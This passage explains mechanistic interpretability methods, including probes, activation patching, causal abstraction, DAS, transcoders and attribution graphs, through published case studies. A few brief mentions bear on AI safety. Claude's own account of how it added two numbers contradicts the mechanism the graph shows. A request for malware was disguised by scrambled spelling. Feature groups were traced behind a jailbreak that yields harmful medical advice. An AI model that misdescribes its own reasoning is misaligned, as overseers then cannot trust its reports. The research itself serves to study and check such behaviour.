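If a well-controlled probe or lens finds Texas in the activations, the information is there in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The network may still not use it, because the answer could come from a memorised link. In Othello-GPT, interventions showed that the network uses its representation of the board, which even very high probe accuracy could not have shown. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes accurately separate legal from illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations, but they left the question of cause to future work.

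A failed probe is even less conclusive. The first linear probes scored 75% because they looked for a variable that made sense to people rather than the one the network used, so the result wrongly suggested that the board wasn't represented linearly. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer or token position. For example, the network might represent Texas at "Dallas" but not at "is" if a later head copies only "Austin" forward.

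The order in which concepts appear across layers adds some evidence. At a single token position, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so if Texas first appears in a later layer than Austin, it can't have helped produce Austin there. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models trained to reason in activations instead of written text. An intermediate value that emerges gradually suggests step-by-step computation, while one that appears unusually early suggests a shortcut.

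Nanda and colleagues tried this on Othello-GPT. They compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the logit lens showed the right legal moves. Surprisingly, from about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. If anything, the comparison should have favoured the board, because a trained probe can often read a layer where the logit lens still gives noise. Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, but the pattern remained when they required only 90% of them, or only those that made the legal moves possible.

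Yet editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves late in the game, giving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits find many of the moves in earlier layers, and that later layers may then use the board to refine them. This resembles the parallel hypothesis about Dallas, and a single probe at a well-chosen layer would have missed it.

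Finding the steps in the expected order supports a chain of reasoning less strongly than finding them out of order counts against it. If Texas appears at layer 10 and Austin at layer 15, the network may have derived Austin from Texas, or it may have derived each directly from Dallas and taken longer to reach Austin.

### Probes and the two levels

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers divide a network into components and try to determine what each one does, while in concept-based interpretability they start with a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. Probing is a concept-based method, and the concept can come from either level of explanation.

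"This square is mine", for example, is a feature with a direction in the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can trace which components wrote that feature, which is the beginning of a feature-level explanation. Nanda and colleagues did this for "empty". A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 77% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads and 99% after them, and the weights showed that those heads copy the list of played squares to later positions. "Mine", "yours" and "empty" are also the values of a variable in a high-level explanation, in which the network computes the board state and then the legal moves. Researchers can test that explanation by using the same probe to choose where to intervene.

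## Testing whether the network uses an intermediate

Because probes can't show whether a network uses an intermediate, researchers change an activation during a run and see what happens to the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Some interventions show only that a part of the network matters, while others can also show which variable that part holds.

### Ablation and activation patching

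The simplest intervention is ablation, which deletes part of an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the network then stops answering "Austin", it needed something in that part, but the experiment doesn't show what. Deleting either the representation of Texas or the information that the question is about a capital would ruin the answer. Later layers may also fail because they receive a value that never occurs in ordinary runs.

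An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because a network may use a component in every ordinary run and still work without it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that normally inactive components can take over when an experimenter disables another one.

Activation patching replaces the activation with one that the network computed on another input. For example:

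1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the saved activation.
3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and helps determine the answer. That information could be the landmark, the country or the finished answer "Paris", and this one patch isn't enough to tell which.

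### When the second hop starts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used ablation and patching to study when a model takes each step of a two-hop question. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To filter out stored associations, they dropped a question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after they removed either the song or the word "performer". They tested six open models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion weights.

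They read the activations with Patchscopes, which is itself a form of patching. It copies an activation into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation"), and the model then continues the text. If the model goes on to describe John Lennon, the copied activation represented him. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can reveal names several tokens long.

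When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of the song title, at layer 7.7 on average, and the answer first appeared at the last word of the prompt, at layer 16.9. Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 49% of these questions and the answer in 71%. The order was the same in all six models, but the gap was smaller in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, from layer 27.1 to layer 30.7.

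For the second hop to use the result of the first, information has to move from the song title to the last word. Biran and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last word to the end of the title in seven consecutive layers. They also used two ways of reading the activations, and counted the transfer as detected if any of the three methods gave a positive result. They detected it in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. Because a positive result from either reading method was enough, these figures don't measure how often the connection was necessary.

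Patchscopes sometimes found the bridge entity at the last word too, but in three of the six models it first appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. This fits the two-step account less well. The two averages come from different sets of questions, so they don't rule out a lookup at the last word, but they are also consistent with other routes to the answer, which Biran and colleagues think probably exist.

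The order of the steps fits the earlier suggestion that a model may find the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues used back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the model again, so that the model could use its early layers a second time. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had got wrong even though it had stored both facts.

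These percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 40-layer model has up to 780 pairs. The timing evidence is mixed. On questions the models got wrong, the bridge entity appeared later than usual in four models but slightly earlier in the other two. A late first hop is therefore a plausible cause of some failures but not all of them, as Balesni and colleagues' experiment with the order of the facts also suggested.

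### Interchange interventions

Unlike these tests, an interchange intervention compares the network with a stated algorithm. The operation is the same as in activation patching, and some researchers use the two names for the same thing, but here the researcher also works out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The base is the input whose run the researcher changes, and the source is the input that supplies the new value.

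A badly chosen source can make a swap uninformative. Suppose the base is the Dallas prompt and the source is the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The network should answer "Sacramento" whether the swap moved the state (California) or the finished answer. "The largest city in California is" would be a better source, because moving the state should still give "Sacramento", but moving the finished answer should give "Los Angeles".

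Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. The researcher picks a site, meaning some part of the activation, and copies its value from the source run into the base run.

- If the site holds $S$, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.
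- If it holds only $a$, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.
- If it holds the final answer, the output should be 15.
- If the network doesn't use the site, the output should stay at 6.

An output of 9 would be ambiguous, because a site that held only $b$ or only $c$ would give 9 as well. The source (5, 7, 4) would separate them, with 10 for $a$, 11 for $b$ and 7 for $c$. Researchers therefore use many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here are five invented swaps at one site:

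| Base | Source | If the site holds S | If it holds only a | If it holds the answer | If it is unused | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (5, 7, 4) | 15 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| (0, 4, 1) | (7, 2, 6) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| (2, 2, 5) | (3, 1, 1) | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| (6, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 8) | 7 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

The hypothesis that the site holds $S$ matches four of the five outputs, so its IIA is 80%. The hypotheses that the site holds only $a$ or the final answer score 0%. But the hypothesis that the network ignores the site scores 40%, so 80% is weaker evidence for $S$ than it seems. Both the $S$ hypothesis and this one match the fourth output, because $S$ is 4 in the base and the source, so the swap should change nothing. Without that swap, they score 75% and 25%.

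Even a perfect score would not prove that the site holds the sum of $a$ and $b$. A site that held the two numbers separately, without adding them, would also give 12 on the first swap, since copying both numbers has the same effect as copying their sum. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether copying some smaller part of the site transfers $a$ alone.

### Causal abstraction

If a network and an algorithm respond alike to every matched intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the algorithm and $\tau$ for a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Then for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the map covers,

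$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

On the left side, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the change first, then run the algorithm. In the adding example, $\tau$ would read the value of $S$ from the site and ignore most of the network's other numbers.

Under this definition, a high-level explanation can leave out nearly everything in the network and still be correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory and treats ablation and activation patching as special cases. Researchers have also used the theory to analyze weather patterns and human brains. Exact abstraction is rare in trained networks, so researchers usually report IIA to measure how close an algorithm comes to it.

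### Distributed alignment search

The adding example assumed that the researcher knew where to look. In a real network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also hold other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden numbers mixes p and q. When the first hidden number from a run on (true, true) is copied into a run on (false, true), the network still outputs "false", although the algorithm predicts "true". Undoing the rotation before the swap makes the network match the algorithm every time.

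Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a suitable rotation from examples:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
2. Replace a few of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the output moves closer to what the algorithm predicts, and repeat with new pairs.

The network's own weights stay fixed. In the simplest case the variable occupies a single direction $v$ of length one, and the swap is

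$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

which changes how far the activation points along $v$ and nothing else.

Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on a small network trained to detect whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. DAS found sites for the two intermediates, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an IIA of 100%. In another test, a language model classified whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100% for an intermediate that recorded whether the first word implied the second. But this site contained separate representations of the two words, like a site that holds $a$ and $b$ but not their sum. The sites in the first network did not split up in this way.

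### Alpaca's price comparisons

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply DAS to a large general-purpose language model, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights that others had trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

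Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers couldn't show which one Alpaca used. They then looked for each algorithm's variables in Alpaca, using an extended version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

| What the intermediate holds | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
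| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| The two limits together, as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The algorithms that compare the price with the limits fit the network much better than those that use the midpoint or the interval. The algorithms in the top two rows are compatible, since one includes the other's variable, though in general several algorithms can fit one network. The variables were clearest around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and appeared again at the last token. Where DAS succeeded, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

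DAS had trained a rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers to produce these matches, so Wu and colleagues checked whether it had merely memorised them. They trained it on one pair of limits, 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and tested it on another, 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first pair and 95% on the second. It was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

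They also ran DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It fell to 0% on all the transfer tests. The transfer tests are better evidence than the original 86%, because they show that the site in Alpaca keeps its role when the wording and the numbers change.

### The subspace-patching illusion

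DAS searches for a direction that makes the hypothesis succeed, and it can find one in a part of the network that normally plays no role. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that simply copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

In ordinary runs, only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero in these runs, although it could affect the output if it were nonzero.

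If we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second and leaves the third unchanged, yet the output is the same as if $v$ carried the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where John gives Mary a drink and the model must fill in "Mary" at the end of the sentence. The model needs information about which name comes first, and swapping that information should make it score "John" higher. They trained DAS to find a direction for this information among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They measured how far each patch closed the gap between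 the two names' scores. A value above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

| What the patch replaces | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
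| The same direction, without the part that the relevant heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. If the network used that direction, removing this part should make no difference. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers have computed at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend using other methods to check what writes to the direction and what reads from it.

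Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good representation may include such directions. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Without its disconnected part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects the unit.

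That result depends on whether one rescales the vector. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. If one rescales it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the suspicious direction then also gives 5, because the copying network's output depends on only one direction and both vectors now point along it. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this tiny network, though GPT-2's MLP has many more output dimensions and doesn't have this problem.

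Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS failed to find anything because it changed only 4.2% of answers, whereas IIA on the Alpaca task was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that a component that closes nearly half the gap matters because three like it would change the answer.

A deeper disagreement is whether the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out, which a patch along one direction would separate. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely. Their best evidence is that they could still find such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't show that the MLP learned to represent the order of the names.

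### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without it. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, for swaps between real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

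- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are reasonable for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

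Roughly, the proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the map can recover the input and compute any intermediate the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can supply an activation that leads to the required output. In the adding example, one map would show the network computing $a + b$ first, another would show it computing $b + c$ first, and both would score 100%.

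Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the task of comparing two pairs, they replaced the rotation in DAS with a more flexible map, a reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer of the network they studied, which would suggest that the intermediate judgements are no longer available there. The drop disappeared with the reversible network, which also scored over 80% when the network being studied had random weights.

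The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia models, an open family with copies saved throughout training, on a version of the task with two names. The algorithm had one intermediate, the order of the names. The flexible map reached 100% on models with random weights. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the largest map scored nearly 100% on it at every stage. Rotations came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

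But learning such a map is not always possible. One of the algorithms for comparing pairs used a copy of the first object as its intermediate, and no map scored much above 50% for that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small.

A researcher who allows only rotations may miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, but allowing any map makes it possible to confirm any algorithm. Probes raise the same problem, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

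Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They connect it to an older debate in philosophy, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. They respond by distinguishing implementation from explanation. A network implements an algorithm if some map makes the interventions match, and on this minimal definition nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. But an implementation explains the network's behaviour only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases.

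Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are either both matching or both mismatched. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, the same ability should work with arrows in place of faces. If it doesn't, "sameness" was the wrong description of what the child had represented. A map that fits only the cases used to build it could not support such a prediction. The researchers suggest that rotations often generalise because rotations stay close to how networks use information, but expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks.

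Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. But the map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a test set has to differ from the training set in a way that matters. Neither side offers a general rule for choosing such a test set. Accepting the reply also means giving up the idea that a high IIA alone shows which algorithm a network uses.

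Testing for generalisation doesn't catch every mistake either. Makelov and colleagues tested their direction in GPT-2's MLP on new names, objects and sentence patterns, and it still closed 46.7% of the gap. Restricting the map to rotations had not excluded it, because it was a single direction. They exposed the mistake by checking whether the effect depended on a part of the direction that isn't passed on to the rest of the network.

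A convincing test of the Dallas claim would therefore need both checks. A researcher could use prompts about forty states to learn a subspace for "state" in the residual stream, then swap states among the other ten. If the swaps worked only for the forty training states, the map might have memorised which activation produces which capital. The researcher would also need to show that later layers read this subspace in ordinary runs.

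## Building the account up from features

These swap tests start with an algorithm a researcher has already thought of. Researchers can also work in the other direction, by splitting a model's activations into features, tracing which features contributed to which others on a prompt, and only then asking what process the result resembles. Lindsey and colleagues prefer this bottom-up approach because they expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

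A program can build most of the account, but a person or another model has to supply the labels that turn a list of features into a description of a process.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to copy an activation by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. For an activation $x$ it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

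Here $f$ holds one number per feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Apart from a constant, the copy $\hat{x}$ is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

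The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ very long.

This formula has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that copying activations accurately with few features will recover the properties that the network really represents, and many of the resulting features do make sense to people. But Birardi and Paulo cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that copying accuracy and automatic interpretability scores for the features can be similar for a trained transformer and one with random weights. As with probes, a good score alone doesn't show that training produced the structure.

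### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a single activation. To explain how a "Texas" feature leads to an "Austin" feature in a later layer, researchers also have to account for the nonlinear MLPs in between. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts what the MLP will add to the residual stream, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. It is trained with the same penalty on active features as a sparse autoencoder.

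Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, go a step further with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In this formula, $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature strengths there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

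Explanations are shorter when each feature can write to many layers, as in a cross-layer transcoder. When Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer transcoder does not show. If the original model does work that way, the shorter explanation misdescribes it.

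For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. About 235 were active at a typical token, and the normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 21.7%.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, this much disagreement makes the replacement a poor guide to any particular answer.

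To study one prompt, researchers add an error term at every layer and position to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling step at their values from the original run. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the original output on that prompt. These changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

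The changes make the interactions between features simple enough to add up. If a source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, its contribution to a later feature $t$ is

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The total input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature of strength 4 has a weight of 0.5 onto a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature of strength 3 has a weight of 1 onto it. They contribute 2 and 3, for a total of 5. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 4, it needs both contributions to become active.

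An attribution graph records all of this for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It rescales the edges into each node to positive fractions that sum to one, collects them in a matrix $M$, and adds up the paths of every length:

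$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $B$ measures how much one node influences another through all paths. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. On one prompt, where the model had to finish an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised completeness to 0.87.

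### Labels, groups and checks

The next step is the first that requires someone to interpret the features. A researcher looks at the texts on which each remaining feature is most active, the words it makes more likely and the features it connects to, then writes a label such as "Texas". Features in early layers often respond to a particular word and are easy to label, but those in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work.

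Labels can be wrong even for simple features. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from ordinary text, they mistook one for a detector of sums ending in 5. It actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Those sums also end in 5, so the examples they had looked at fit both labels.

Researchers then merge features into groups called supernodes. In the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D matters for the acronym. Similarly, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to Texan law and government, but the researchers ignored the legal aspect when grouping it.

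Researchers often have to merge features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tend to split features more finely. The step "say 'during'" therefore exists in a graph of features only because a person grouped several of them. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they needed.

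Lindsey and colleagues checked the result in the original model. They suppressed a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strengths, or activated a group taken from another prompt, and compared the effects with the graph's edges. They had fixed their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

Some of the agreement is still automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. In a broader check on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of deleting the earlier feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. However, when they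 made the same change in both the local replacement model and the real one, the results were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer, which makes a long chain of features less certain than any of its individual links.

### Dallas, a rhyme and a sum

The graph for the Dallas prompt contained groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "say a capital" made it name things that weren't capitals. The groups for the state and the type of answer can therefore vary separately, which a single stored link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain.

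Besides the swap from Texas to California described earlier, Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. When the new place wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had set up.

In the second case, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. "Rabbit" appears in the finished poem, but the forward passes that produced "His" and "like" did not output it, so for those words it is an intermediate in the sense used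 here.

Changing these features affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, replacing the "like a" construction with one that could lead to "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

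The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked the right features or Claude doesn't always plan, and the graphs can't show which is true.

For two-digit addition, the graph showed parallel paths rather than the method taught in schools. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path estimated the answer at around 92. Another worked out the last digit from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and the two combined to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, Claude answered 98, as if it had kept the tens but added 9 to 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but the same logic would give 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

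The features for pairs of digits, such as "6 plus 9", were a key step, and some step of this kind is necessary. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

where $h(a,b)$ is the input, measured from the threshold, when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, and the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network needs intermediate features for particular pairs.

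When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that longer conversation contained the same parallel paths as before, so a reader who had only Claude's description would have been wrong about the algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to add separately from learning to describe addition, which it picked up from explanations people had written.

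The "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Researchers would be unlikely to look for addition in a list of references, so this is good evidence for Lindsey and colleagues' view that a bottom-up search finds things a list of hypotheses would miss.

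### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. They show that Claude can plan a rhyme or identify a state as a step toward naming its capital, but not how often it does either.

Error terms account for some of the failures. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs and can't be interpreted, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

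Fixing the attention weights also means that a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because a feature marking the text after "(B)" was active. It did not show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that part worked by directing attention. A July 2025 method listed on Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes this research, explains attention through pairs of features and adds the result to the graphs.

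The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that these features are missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

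Reading the graph for one prompt takes an expert an hour or two, so checking a claim about all American cities this way would take weeks.

### Automating the labels

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling. For each feature, the program computes two profiles: how much of the feature's activity comes from each input word, and how much the feature contributes to each likely output. It then groups features with similar profiles of both kinds. One language model proposes a label for each group, and another predicts the profile from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real profile.

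The researchers tested the program on questions about state capitals, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Across eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", labels written by a language model predicted the input profiles about as well as human labels did (0.77 against 0.78) and the output profiles better (0.81 against 0.65). The program tries several labels and keeps the one with the best score, which may explain some of their lead. The program also found groups responsible for a jailbreak that makes the model give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model by changing those groups.

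The groups are less reliable than the labels. ADAG's groups scored 0.07 for separation when the researchers asked for 16 groups and 0.19 when they asked for 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that the groups overlap. The features don't fall into obvious clusters, and a person still chooses how many steps the explanation will have.

Birardi and Paulo, whose eight groups for the Dallas prompt appeared earlier, judge groups of features by their effect on the model's answer. In their method, probe prompting, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules sort the features into groups by where they are active. To test the groups, they suppress the groups for one state in Gemma-2-2B, amplify the groups for another, and check whether the answer changes to the second state's capital. They ran 44,596 such interventions, including controls.

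The swap worked for 72.8% of all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Swapping the same number of random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%, and swapping the features with the most influence in the graph worked for 4.2%, so the success doesn't come from disturbing the model more. In a smaller test where every swap aimed to produce "Austin", the automatic groups worked for 40 of the 49 other states, and groups labelled by a person worked for 38.

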